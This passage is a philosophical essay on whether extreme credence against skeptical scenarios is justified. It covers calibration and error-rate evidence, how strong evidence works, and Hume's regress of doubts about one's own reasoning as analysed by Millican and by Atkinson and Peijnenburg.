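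Huemer prefers his other argument, that only a small fraction of the possible scientists controlling a brain in a vat would give it experiences like ours. They might want to give it intense pleasure, a work of art or the sensation of purple, and a bland life in the early twenty-first century would be an odd choice. Their equipment might also cause delays, and their enormous program would probably have bugs that the brain could notice.

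Huemer declines to estimate this fraction, but its size matters a great deal. Suppose one in 100 groups of scientists want to simulate an ordinary life, one in 100 of those have good enough equipment, and one in 100 of those avoid visible bugs. The fraction is then one in a million. But scientists who can run a vat at all may well be good at it. If half of the groups who want to simulate an ordinary life have the equipment, and half of those avoid visible bugs, the fraction is one in 400. Suppose also that the vat and the ordinary world start out equally probable, and that the ordinary world was practically certain to give us coherent experience. The probability of the vat is then about one in a million in the first case and 0.25% in the second. Both results give us reason to prefer the ordinary world, but only the first would permit extreme credence in it.

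The argument also has less force against Schwitzgebel's main scenarios. We already know that people dream, and Bostrom's simulators have a reason to produce lives like ours because they want to simulate their ancestors. Huemer allows for hypotheses of this kind. He thinks that if a strange theory specifically predicted experiences like ours and would not fit many other kinds of experience, we should treat it as a serious theory about the world, as astronomers came to treat Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves.

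### Why the doubt may feel stronger than it should

In *Why We Doubt* (2023), Ángel Pinillos takes a psychological approach, asking what makes people think they do not know that they are not brains in vats. Gonnerman and Waterman set out his argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. We often judge knowledge by a rule of thumb: people do not know a claim if their main reason for believing it would be the same if the claim were false. I remember where I parked, but I would remember it just as well if someone had stolen the car, so I may feel that I do not know where it is.
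2. The rule of thumb is a substitute for a Bayesian rule. If I was not confident enough of a claim to know it, and then learn something I was certain to learn even if the claim was false, I still do not know it.
3. When a rule of thumb supports a belief but the rule it stands in for does not, the belief loses its justification. A builder who judges by eye that a pipe should be 20 feet long should stop believing it when the tape measure shows 21.
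4. The rule of thumb implies that I do not know I am not a brain in a vat. The Bayesian rule does not imply this, because I was already very confident that I have hands, and so that I am not a handless brain.
5. I am therefore not justified in believing that I do not know.

Gonnerman and Waterman doubt that the fourth step helps many people. They think that when someone raises the possibility that we are brains in vats, most of us say only "it seems to me that I have hands", and those who simply answer that they have hands are the least likely to have felt the doubt. Gonnerman and Waterman also think Pinillos needs much more evidence about how people reason.

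If we use Pinillos's argument to show that we were entitled to be very confident of having hands, its fourth step assumes that conclusion. The step also requires only enough confidence for knowledge, which may be well below 99.999%. Pinillos may have removed one reason to deny that we know we have hands, but he has not shown how confident we should be that we have them.

Moretti and Shogenji, in *Skepticism and Epistemic Closure*, consider another diagnosis, although they prefer a different response to skepticism. Psychologists told people about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice. Many judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description makes it more likely that Linda is a feminist, and one explanation is that people confuse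 this rise in probability with a high probability. We may make the same mistake about the demon. As White showed, seeming to see a hand raises the probability of a demon who produces that appearance, so we may feel that the demon is probable even if its probability has only risen from one in a billion to two in a billion.

The diagnosis works only if the demon was improbable to begin with. Moretti and Shogenji point out that no experience could have made it improbable, because a skeptic can always adjust the demon's plans to include that experience. We would therefore have to justify the demon's low probability independently of all experience, which they find highly questionable.

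### What could fix the demon's probability

One candidate is simplicity. "A demon causes all my experiences" is a very short hypothesis, but it predicts nothing in particular. Huemer compares such hypotheses to an imaginary philosopher's alternative to Newton's theory of gravity, in which God wills the planets to move as they do. God could have willed any other paths, so this alternative gives almost no probability to the ones we observe. A demon hypothesis that did predict our experiences would have to describe both the demon and the whole world it means to show us.

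We can estimate how probable hypotheses are relative to each other by halving a hypothesis's probability for each additional binary digit needed to state it. If the demon hypothesis takes 17 more digits than the ordinary-world hypothesis, it is less than 1/100,000 as probable. That is a small difference in length, since computers commonly use eight digits for a single letter. But the number of digits depends on the language in which we write the hypotheses, and a language with a short symbol for "everything is a demon's illusion" could state the demon hypothesis in very few. We would need a reason to prefer one language to another before we could rely on the result.

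Another candidate is indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide the possibilities. The demon gets 50% if they are "demon" and "no demon", but 25% if they are a demon, a dream, a simulation and the ordinary world. Huemer discusses a similar problem about a journey of 100 miles that took between one and two hours. The chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we treat all durations as equally likely, and 2/3 if we treat all speeds as equally likely. He prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the duration, but he has no complete method for finding the right division.

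Schwarz shows that giving all possibilities equal weight would also undermine ordinary predictions. Some possible worlds are just like ours until today and turn into plum jam tomorrow. He says that, on any way of counting, worlds that break the pattern like this are at least as numerous as those that continue it. So anyone who confidently expects the world to be here tomorrow already gives some possibilities much more weight than others.

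Schwarz therefore holds that rationality requires us to give negligible credence to scenarios in which our senses deceive us. This is close to a convention that everyone must adopt before looking at any evidence. He admits that it begs the question against someone who believes we live in a simulation, and thinks we should not try to argue from premises skeptics would accept. That seems reasonable, since even Schwitzgebel has to trust his memory of what dream researchers have written. But one in a million and 10⁻²⁵ are both negligible in daily life, and the requirement does not determine which to choose. Schwarz describes himself as only "moderately confident" that he does not live in a simulation.

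We need only an upper limit on the probability of a skeptical scenario to justify extreme credence. If we give more than 100,000 demon stories equal probability, and at most one of them can be true, each must have a probability below 1 in 100,000. But, as with lottery tickets, this sets no limit on the probability that any one of them, no matter which, is true.

Some people object that nobody can rigorously assess the probabilities of skeptical scenarios. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel agrees, but replies that if we don't know how certain to be, 100% seems exactly the wrong choice. He is right about that, but where we have no grounds for doubt, as with the demon, not knowing how certain to be gives us no more reason to choose 99% than 99.9999%.

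## How often very confident judgments are wrong

The third step of the residual-error argument is that every anti-skeptical argument has some chance of being wrong. Few people would deny this, but it matters whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. We can try to estimate it by counting how often people are wrong when they feel sure. Extreme credence requires an error rate of at most one in 100,000.

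### Ten thousand statements as secure as "53 is prime"

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky proposes a test for high credences. If you are 99.99% confident that 2 + 2 = 4, you are claiming that you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, you are claiming about one error in a million statements, which he calculates would take about a year to make at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

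He thinks 2 + 2 = 4 might pass the test at 99.99%, because it is extremely simple and everyone takes it for granted. He doubts that "53 is a prime number" would pass. The 10,000 statements could not all be about primes, since each would need a new method, and he expects anyone who tried to make them would get more than one wrong.

Peter de Blanc's 2008 blog post, also called *Infinite Certainty*, includes a chat log that shows how such failures happen. De Blanc asked a friend to promise him $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime. The friend agreed, and made the same promise for 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. He turned down 27, accepted 29 and 31, turned down 33, and carried on like this until he reached 51, which he accepted within about eight seconds even though it is 3 × 17. The friend was wrong about one of the thirteen numbers he accepted, and he pointed out that he had been awake for 24 hours.

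A short proof would have prevented his mistake. If a whole number greater than 1 is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so we need to try only 2, 3, 5 and 7. 53 is not divisible by 2 or 5, because it is odd and does not end in 5 or 0. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and the nearest multiples of 7 are 49 and 56. So 53 is prime, and the same check shows that 51 is not, because it is a multiple of 3.

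The story also shows a weakness in the test. A well-calibrated person who is 99.99% sure of each of 10,000 statements should expect about one of them to be false. But someone may be entitled to be 99.99% sure of one statement without being able to produce 9,999 others that are equally secure. Such statements may be hard to think of, and anyone who has to keep finding them will get tired and let in weaker ones. De Blanc's friend was careless about 51, but this didn't give him a reason to be less sure of 7.

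*Advancing Certainty* also argues that high confidence seems absurd because we picture ourselves talking endlessly. Komponisto suggests that we instead imagine programming our whole model of the world into a computer, which judges thousands of cases in a few seconds. The computer wouldn't tire, but it would still repeat any mistakes in our model.

Larger numbers leave more room for error. The number 1159 looks prime but is 19 × 61, and few readers would notice if it appeared in a list of primes. To check a number of that size by hand, you may have to try all eleven primes up to 31. You could write a program instead, but programs have bugs. In a forum debate about these examples, someone posted a few lines of code and considered them simple enough to trust with very high stakes after an hour's checking. Another participant noticed that the program did not count 2 as a prime, although it was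 right about 1159.

Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. At that rate, someone who tries four possible factors of 53 has about a 0.4% chance of making a mistake, which is too high for 99.99% confidence. But if two people check independently, the chance that both make a mistake is only about 1 in 60,000, and 53 might be prime even if both do. A great many people have checked it, so our confidence can be higher than any one person's reliability at arithmetic would justify, and Yudkowsky is probably wrong about 53.

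### A lottery device and the Large Hadron Collider

Yudkowsky found that his own opinions did not fit his test. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he writes that a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than switching on the Large Hadron Collider. This suggests he puts the risk from the collider below one in a million. But he does not think he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

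He is not happy that his two opinions are inconsistent, but he refuses to change one just to make them agree. He would rather wait until he can see which change would make him more accurate.

The word "authority" may explain part of the conflict. Two statements can rest on equally careful arguments without being equally probable, because their probability also depends on how likely each is to be true if its argument fails. Suppose a million statements each rest on a good physics paper. Some of the papers will contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes will lead to false statements, for example about a particle's mass. But, as Johnson pointed out, a flaw in the collider's safety assessment would not imply that the collider is dangerous. We can therefore expect more than one false statement in the million and still put the risk from the collider below one in a million.

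Yudkowsky also objects to inventing probabilities. At a conference, he heard a speaker put the chance of a flaw in the collider's safety case, and the chance of disaster given a flaw, at 1 in 1,000 or more each. He would have accepted the argument without the figures, but he thought they gave it an undeserved "air of authority". In his view, "numbers should come from numbers". Most of the probabilities philosophers have given for demons and small simulations would not meet this standard, but psychologists can measure how often confident people are mistaken.

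### What happens when people say they are sure

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein conducted in 1977. Volunteers chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong several times in a hundred, which is tens of thousands of times as often as those odds implied.

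Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and shrinks as the questions get easier, and people tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. The textbook also reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right.

People can be underconfident overall and still make many confident mistakes. In the survey *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, doctors training in anaesthesiology answered 13 questions about how to establish that a patient is brain-dead. They got 81% right but felt confident about only 64% of their answers. Of those confident answers, 9.2% were wrong, and about half of the doctors made at least one confident mistake. However, they had said only that they were confident, not that they were 99.999% sure.

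Some wrong answers feel especially convincing. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports studies of problems like this with German, American and Portuguese participants. People who got these problems wrong were as confident as they were when they got general-knowledge questions right. Descartes worried that a false sum might feel as obvious to him as a true one, and trick problems come close to this even when no demon is deceiving us. However, people who solved the problems correctly were more confident than those who got them wrong, so feeling sure is some evidence of being right.

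### Mistakes in careful work

An argument against the demon is more like a research paper than a quick quiz answer, because its author has had time to check it and other experts may have reviewed it. Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of serious flaws in papers from the number that journals retract. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers escape notice or don't need to be retracted.

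Mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues estimate from studies of hospital drug errors that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. They expect people who assess catastrophic risks to be better at arithmetic and to have more time to check their work, but not to be many orders of magnitude more reliable. A whole field can also share a mistake. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the number is 46.

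Ord and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Emili García-Berthou and Carles Alcaraz, which found that about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. The study looked at p-values, which give the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Readers can often check a published p-value by recalculating it from other figures in the same paper.

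Many of the mismatches hardly matter. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, notes that 21 of the 181 p-values from *Nature* had problems, but three of these came from a single table that gave a value as 0.001 when the researchers presumably meant "less than 0.001". A much larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found that 9.7% of p-values did not match the other figures, but only 1.4% were so far off that the correction could change whether the result counted as statistically significant. Most of the mistakes therefore left the main conclusion standing, and a proof that there is no demon might likewise fail without its conclusion being false.

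García-Berthou and Alcaraz made a mistake of their own when they also argued that the last digits of the figures in *Nature* were too uneven to be due to chance, which suggested careless rounding. Jeng showed that their test treated a last digit as if it could be any value from 0 to 9, such as 2.68, rather than only a whole number. With a suitable test, the unevenness was no longer statistically significant. By then, the original paper had received a great deal of attention for two years without anyone pointing out the mistake.

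Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, criticized Jeng for stopping there. They collected another 190 p-values and found that the digits were clearly uneven after all, but they thought the likely cause was selective reporting by researchers and journals rather than careless rounding. The original paper had therefore used an invalid test to reach a true conclusion about the digits, and had probably explained it wrongly. Phillips and colleagues add that everyone in the exchange, themselves included, had missed another statistician's point that the digits would be uneven even if nobody made any errors.

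These figures support the third step of the residual-error argument. If specialists who can check their results against data make serious mistakes at rates of 0.1% or more, it would be surprising for philosophers arguing about Descartes's demon to have an error rate below one in 100,000. Philosophers also get much less feedback than weather forecasters do.

### Which record applies to "I have hands"

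Any judgment belongs to many classes with different error rates, and it is often unclear which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. "I have hands" belongs to the class of everything people feel sure about, including wrong answers to quiz questions, and also to the class of simple observations people make about their own bodies in good light. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that people are wrong about having hands 0.1% of the time.

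The second class seems far more relevant, but few researchers have tested anything like it, and very low error rates are hard to measure. If people are wrong about something once in 100,000 times, a check of 300,000 cases would still find no mistakes about 5% of the time. We would therefore need about 300,000 cases without an error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. No experiment on general knowledge has tested close to that many cases.

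Daily life may provide a better record. Billions of people see and use their hands every day, and hardly any of them later discover that the hands were not there. This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes about having hands are extremely rare, so we can be extremely confident that we are not making one. But the record contains only mistakes that someone discovered. If a demon were deceiving all of us about our hands, we would have discovered no more mistakes than we have now, so we cannot use the record to estimate how probable the demon is.

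"I am awake" is different in this respect, because people who wrongly believe it usually wake up and can count the mistake if they remember the dream. Sleep researchers could in principle estimate how often the thought "I am awake" occurs in dreams and use that estimate in place of the figure Schwitzgebel had to guess.

*Advancing Certainty* raises another problem with using past mistakes as evidence. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin was confident that the Earth was too young for evolution by natural selection. Komponisto argues that once we have understood why such predictions failed and corrected our methods, the old failures tell us little about new predictions. This is reasonable for mistakes we have understood. But Ord and colleagues point out that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about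 yet. He could hardly have found that mistake by checking his reasoning more carefully. Our own arguments may contain mistakes of the same kind, so the old failures are still some evidence that new predictions could be wrong.

### How a stranger's name can overcome odds of a million to one

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence Is Common* that people earn high confidence all the time, though the experiments may make it seem hard to earn. Someone once asked him his name, and he told them. He guesses that they would then have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license said "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had this name were at best 1 to 1,000,000. If so, his answer multiplied the odds by at least 20 million.

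We can express such changes in log odds, the logarithm of the odds. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Situation | Odds in favour | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's name is Mark Xu, before he speaks | 1 to 1,000,000 | −19.9 bits |
| Even chance | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| The stranger's name is Mark Xu, after he speaks | 20 to 1 | 4.3 bits |
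| Extreme credence | 99,999 to 1 | 16.6 bits |

The stranger's answer provided about 24 bits. Another 12 or so would be enough for extreme credence.

His answer is such strong evidence because people called Mark Xu usually give that name, and almost nobody else does. An answer is weak evidence if people would probably give it whether or not it was true. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply to Xu, gives the example of someone who answers "no" when asked whether he is evil. That answer provides at most about one bit of evidence, because evil people would usually say no too.

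A lottery result works the same way as the name. Suppose a newspaper reports that 429,783 won, out of a million possible numbers, and such reports are right 99% of the time. If 429,783 won, there was a 99% chance that the newspaper would print it. If another number won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake, which has a 1% chance, and then print 429,783 out of all the wrong numbers. The chance of both is about one in 100 million. The report is therefore about 99 million times as likely if 429,783 won, which turns odds of about a million to one against it into odds of 99 to 1 in favour.

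But the report raises our confidence from one in a million to 99%, which is exactly how reliable the newspaper is, and reading it again will not raise it further. In a comment on Xu's essay, Marcello Herreshoff describes the same limit. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driver's license can make us more than 99.9% sure of someone's name. He thinks strong evidence much more often makes an improbable claim worth considering than makes a probable claim nearly certain. White's argument that experience cannot rule out a machine that produces that experience limits our confidence in the same way.

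A second, independent source can greatly raise the limit. Suppose two newspapers, each 99% reliable, get their information separately and print the same number. For that number to be wrong, both must have made a mistake and arrived at the same wrong number out of nearly a million. The odds that they are right are about ten billion to one. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both copied a wrong number from the same press release, our doubt cannot fall much below that, as with arguments that share a weakness.

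People usually have several kinds of evidence that they have hands. They see and feel them, pick up cups with them and shake hands with other people. Ordinary mistakes would seldom make all these experiences agree, so together the experiences can make such mistakes far less probable than 1 in 100,000. But a demon could produce all these experiences, just as one press release can mislead two newspapers.

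## Whether doubts about one's own reasoning add up

People can misjudge how often they make mistakes. Someone who is 99% sure of an anti-skeptical argument may wonder whether 99% is the right figure, and then whether to trust their answer to that. If every new doubt lowered their confidence in the argument, even a tiny initial doubt might eventually leave them with none.

### From knowledge to probability, and from probability to nothing

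In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argues that pure reasoning would lead to this result. He starts with mathematics, whose rules are certain but are applied by fallible people. He thinks we should therefore check each piece of reasoning against how often our understanding has deceived us. A mathematician does not fully trust a proof he has just discovered. He becomes more confident each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve, and most confident when the learned world accepts it. Hume takes this gradual increase to show that the mathematician only ever had a probability.

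Hume denies that very short sums are an exception. He argues that we can shorten a long addition bit by bit until only two numbers are left, without ever finding the point at which probability turns into knowledge. This is not decisive, since some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Hume answers that knowledge, unlike baldness, is either entirely present or entirely absent. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that most reasoning is fallible, which few people would deny.

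So far Hume has moved only from certainty to high probability. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018), Millican calls this step the Uncertainty Argument and accepts it. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost him $1,000. If he has got 95% of such equations right, he should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance against a mistake, however certain the rules of algebra are.

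Millican calls the second part the Regress Argument. I used my fallible mind to estimate that I am 95% reliable, so that estimate may be wrong too. Hume says that reason therefore obliges us to add a new doubt. Even if we decide that the estimate was good, that decision is only probable, which weakens the original belief further. A fourth doubt then weakens the decision, and so on without end. Hume concludes that no belief could survive, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

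*The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson 2020) takes its title from the philosopher David Stove's verdict on this argument. The argument has also had many defenders since the 1980s.

### Multiplying the doubts

The simplest way to quantify the regress is to multiply. If each doubt leaves us with 99% of the confidence we had before it, two doubts leave 98.01%. A hundred doubts leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, a thousand leave about 0.004%, and the remaining confidence approaches zero as the number of doubts grows.

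Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume, pointed out that endless reductions can add up to a finite amount if they shrink fast enough. If the first doubt took away 1%, and each later doubt took away half as much as the one before, they would take away only about 2% in all. Robert Fogelin replies on Hume's behalf that the argument only requires the chance of error to stay above some fixed minimum at every level. That seems fair, because people are unlikely to become more and more reliable as their questions about themselves become more abstract.

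A limit of zero is also the wrong result for Hume. If the probability that two and three make five were zero, we should be certain that they do not, but Hume expected us to end up with no opinion. Millican therefore suggests reading Hume's probabilities on a scale where 1 is certainty that the claim is true, −1 is certainty that it is false, and 0 is indifference, which we would call a probability of 50%.

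Millican illustrates the difference with two examples. If a bet pays only when every horse in a series wins, we should expect to lose it once the series is long enough. A message passed through enough people becomes worthless as evidence, but this gives us no reason to think it is false. Hume's conclusion fits the message better, but simply multiplying probabilities describes the bet.

### Adding the missing term

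Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, find a more basic mistake in the multiplication. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. He thinks he is good at such sums, but he might be wrong. Multiplying counts only the cases in which he has judged his ability correctly, but he could be worse at arithmetic than he thinks and still have the right answer, perhaps because two slips cancelled out. The fourth step of the residual-error argument leaves out the same kind of case, and the law of total probability again supplies the missing term.

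Suppose that each judgment in the chain has a probability of 0.99 if the next judgment, which concerns its reliability, is right, and 0.04 if the next judgment is wrong. Let *x* be our credence in one judgment and *y* our credence in the next. Then:

*x* = 0.99*y* + 0.04(1 − *y*) = 0.04 + 0.95*y*

If we take the next judgment for granted, *y* is 1 and *x* is 0.99. If we doubt that judgment too but take the one after it for granted, *y* is 0.99 and *x* falls to 0.9805. The table shows what happens to the original belief as we add more doubts.

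| Number of doubts | Multiplying by 0.99 each time | Including the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98.01% | 98.05% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 81.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 80.1% |
| Endless | 0% | 80% |

We can find the limit without calculating every step. In an endless chain, each judgment has another endless chain behind it with the same numbers, so our credence should be the same at every level. That means *x* equals *y*:

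1. *x* = 0.04 + 0.95*x*
2. 0.05*x* = 0.04
3. *x* = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8

The chain approaches this value because each doubt reduces the distance from 0.8 by 5%. It would approach 0.8 even if we started by assuming the last judgment was certainly wrong.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, derive the general formula. If each judgment has probability α of being right when the next is right, and β when the next is wrong, the probability of the first judgment approaches β/(1 − α + β) as the chain grows. With α below 1, this limit is zero only if β is zero. If β were zero, a judgment would be certain to be wrong whenever we had misjudged its reliability. There is no reason to believe that, since someone who overestimates their skill at arithmetic still gets some sums right.

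The formula also gives the indifference that Hume wanted, a limit of 50%, if α is 0.99 and β is 0.01. These numbers suit a yes-or-no message that each messenger has a 1% chance of reversing, since a reversed message is probably false. They don't suit Maurice, because he would have to get 99% of his sums wrong if he had misjudged his ability, which is far worse than being less good at arithmetic than he thought.

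Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that the effect of each further doubt shrinks to nothing as the regress continues. In the table's example, the first doubt lowers our credence by a full percentage point, the tenth by about 0.6 points and the hundredth by about 0.006 points. They suspect that Hume mistook this for a weakening of the original belief, because he lacked the mathematics to tell the two apart. With other numbers, the original belief becomes more probable as doubts are added. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.3, and we start with an even chance that the last judgment is right, our credence rises from 55% after one doubt towards 60%.

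Later philosophers also overlooked the term that Hume missed. C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, since otherwise an endless series of probabilities would multiply to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in 1948. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg recount, Hans Reichenbach pointed it out to Russell in a letter, and Russell admitted it. Lewis still doubted that an endless series could have a limit other than zero, and Reichenbach died in 1953 without giving him an example. Atkinson and Peijnenburg provide one in which α is 3/4, β is 3/8 and the limit is 3/5.

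The regress therefore need not destroy a belief. But a fall from 99% to 80% would still matter a great deal to anyone who hoped for near-certainty, so we have to ask whether these doubts should lower our confidence at every level.

### Whether the estimate is too high or too low

Reid objected that if I check my reliability and the result is favourable, I should become more confident, not less. Whether he is right depends on how confident I was before. Suppose I solve an equation and then learn that I get 95% of such equations right. This should lower my confidence if I was certain of my answer, but raise it if I thought I had only an even chance of being right.

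The same applies to doubts about the 95%. Millican (2024), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, asks why we should assume that a mistaken estimate is too optimistic, when it might just as well be too pessimistic. Suppose I consider it equally likely that I get 1% or 9% of equations wrong. The average is 5%, so $50 is still a fair price for the insurance. That average already allows for my uncertainty about the rate, so the uncertainty gives me no reason to subtract anything more.

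Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, show that doubting one's reasoning can raise or lower a credence. In their first example, someone with a credence of 0.9 becomes only 80% sure that she reasoned well, and thinks her credence should be 0.6 if she reasoned badly. Her new credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.84. In their second example, she starts at 0.8, becomes 70% sure that she reasoned well, and thinks that any mistake made her too cautious, so that her credence should have been 0.95. Her credence rises to about 0.85. To get Hume's result, we would need to know that our mistakes always make us overconfident and do not shrink too quickly from one level of doubt to the next. Roush and colleagues conclude that we cannot know this by logic alone.

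Some of Hume's defenders say that the regress makes our estimate vaguer without lowering it. I might start by putting my reliability between 94% and 96%, then doubt those limits and widen them, until I can say only that it is between 0% and 100%. But Roush and colleagues point out that the range never gets that wide if each widening is half the size of the one before. We might also find that the original range was too wide. Millican adds that the proposal does not fit Hume, who thought of a belief as having one particular strength.

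Hume's assumption about direction is more plausible for extreme credences, because a tiny error rate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Suppose I am 99% sure that I make a certain kind of mistake once in a million times, and think there is a 1% chance that I make it once in a thousand times. My average error rate is then about 11 in a million. If I started with a credence of 99.9999%, considering my own reliability once makes my doubt about eleven times as large, which is too large for extreme credence.

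Further doubts may raise my average rate again. If I decide that the 1% should have been 2%, it rises to about 21 in a million. But as long as one in a thousand is the worst rate I consider possible, no number of further doubts can raise the average above that.

### Whether we have to keep going

Millican's main objection is that we are never rationally obliged to enter the regress. Most discussions of Hume's argument are abstract, and he thinks its weakness becomes obvious when we work through an example such as the quadratic equation.

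Normally, if I am worried about my answer, I should check the algebra. The offer of insurance gives me a reason to estimate my own reliability too, which I can do from my old school marks. If I then worry that my estimate of 95% is wrong, I should count the marks again, and perhaps I now get 97%. Nothing so far requires me to estimate how good I am at estimating my reliability.

Such an estimate could be useful in an unusual case. Suppose someone has checked many of my past estimates of my reliability and found that they were always three points too high. I should then lower 95% to 92% and pay more for the insurance. But I would have no reason to change my solution to the equation, which would still be far more likely to be right than any other. I can make this correction only because I have a record of my past estimates. Hardly anyone has a record of how well they assess such corrections,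 let alone of how well they assess those assessments.

Millican adds that the regress conflicts with Hume's own starting point, that we should judge our reasoning by its record of success. By that standard, endless self-doubt is a terrible method, because it would make someone who gets 19 out of 20 equations right abandon every answer.

William Morris defends the obligation, arguing that if we assess our first judgment because it is fallible, we have to assess that assessment for the same reason. He calls stopping after one round "sheer dogmatism" unless assessments of that kind are infallible. Henry Allison similarly thinks that a fully responsible but fallible reasoner could find no principled place to stop. Millican's example suggests that we have a principled reason to stop when we run out of information that could improve the estimate.

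Morris is right that people are not reliable just because they have no record of their mistakes. Someone who has never tested their estimates should be less confident in them than someone who has tested theirs. But the person without a record can allow for this when settling on a credence, and if they do so properly, they don't need to lower it again at each level for the same ignorance.

### Hume's use of the argument

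Hume does not expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He says that neither he nor anyone else ever sincerely and constantly held that everything is uncertain, because nature forces us to judge just as it forces us to breathe. After the first two rounds of doubt, our thinking becomes strained and unnatural, and later doubts have little effect on us. He compares this to a tragedy whose heroes are so witty about their misfortunes that the audience has to think too hard to be moved.

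He uses this to support his theory of belief. If beliefs came from reasoning alone, he argues, the regress would destroy them. We find no error in the regress but keep believing, so belief must be more a matter of feeling than of thought.

David Owen and Don Garrett think Hume was mainly concerned with whether our beliefs would keep their force, not with calculating probabilities. On Owen's reading, repeated reflection threatens to weaken an idea until it is no longer a belief. Millican replies that this is psychologically implausible, since most people feel no urge to keep doubting and are in no danger of losing their beliefs this way.

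Donald Ainslie takes Hume's target to be the view that the mind oversees its own thoughts and decides which to accept, a view he finds in the Stoics and Descartes. Millican thinks Ainslie may well be right, but that this reading makes the fault in the regress more damaging. Hume's inference works only if reason requires endless doubt. If it does not, people who keep their beliefs may be reasoning well, and the fact that they keep them is no evidence about whether belief is a feeling.

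Millican suspects that Hume came to see the problem himself. Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) is full of examples but leaves out the regress. In it, Hume also rejects the demand, which he associates with Descartes, that we prove our faculties reliable before we use them. He recommends that we review our conclusions frequently, which is what Millican would have us do with the equation. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the *Enquiry* also omits other topics from the *Treatise*, such as personal identity.

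### How much a tiny doubt can grow

Doubts about our own reasoning can change how far we trust the anti-skeptical argument. But even if there is an endless series of such doubts, our credence that we have hands must stay between what it should be if the argument is sound and what it should be if it is not. Atkinson and Peijnenburg make the same point about Maurice's sum.

Suppose we are 99.9% confident that the argument is sound, in which case it rules out a demon, and that there is a 1% chance of a demon if it is unsound. The probability of a demon is then 1 in 100,000, which is just low enough to allow extreme credence. The table shows how this probability rises if further doubts reduce our confidence in the argument, and how much less those doubts matter if a demon is very improbable even if the argument is unsound.

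| Trust in the argument | Credence in having hands, if a failed argument leaves a 1% chance of a demon | Credence in having hands, if it leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.999% | 99.9999999% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 99.99998% |
| 0% | 99% | 99.9999% |

In the middle column, doubts about the argument can easily rule out extreme credence, although they can never lower the probability that we have hands below 99%. In the last column, we can keep extreme credence even if we stop trusting the argument altogether.

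Nobody has given a good reason to think that an infinite regress of doubts about our own reasoning should reduce our trust in a philosophical proof from 99.9% to 80%. The long record of failed philosophical proofs is a better reason to reduce it. Someone who trusts a new proof at 99.9% has probably not taken that record into account and should lower the figure, perhaps by a lot.

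## Whether knowing one is fallible requires lower confidence

The record of failed proofs is evidence about philosophers' reasoning, not about demons. Evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning is called higher-order evidence. It can clearly help people who have reasoned badly. It is less clear how people should respond to it if they have reasoned flawlessly, because it may then lead them away from the truth. Anyone with a sound argument against the demon would be in that position.

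### A correct proof and a reason to doubt it

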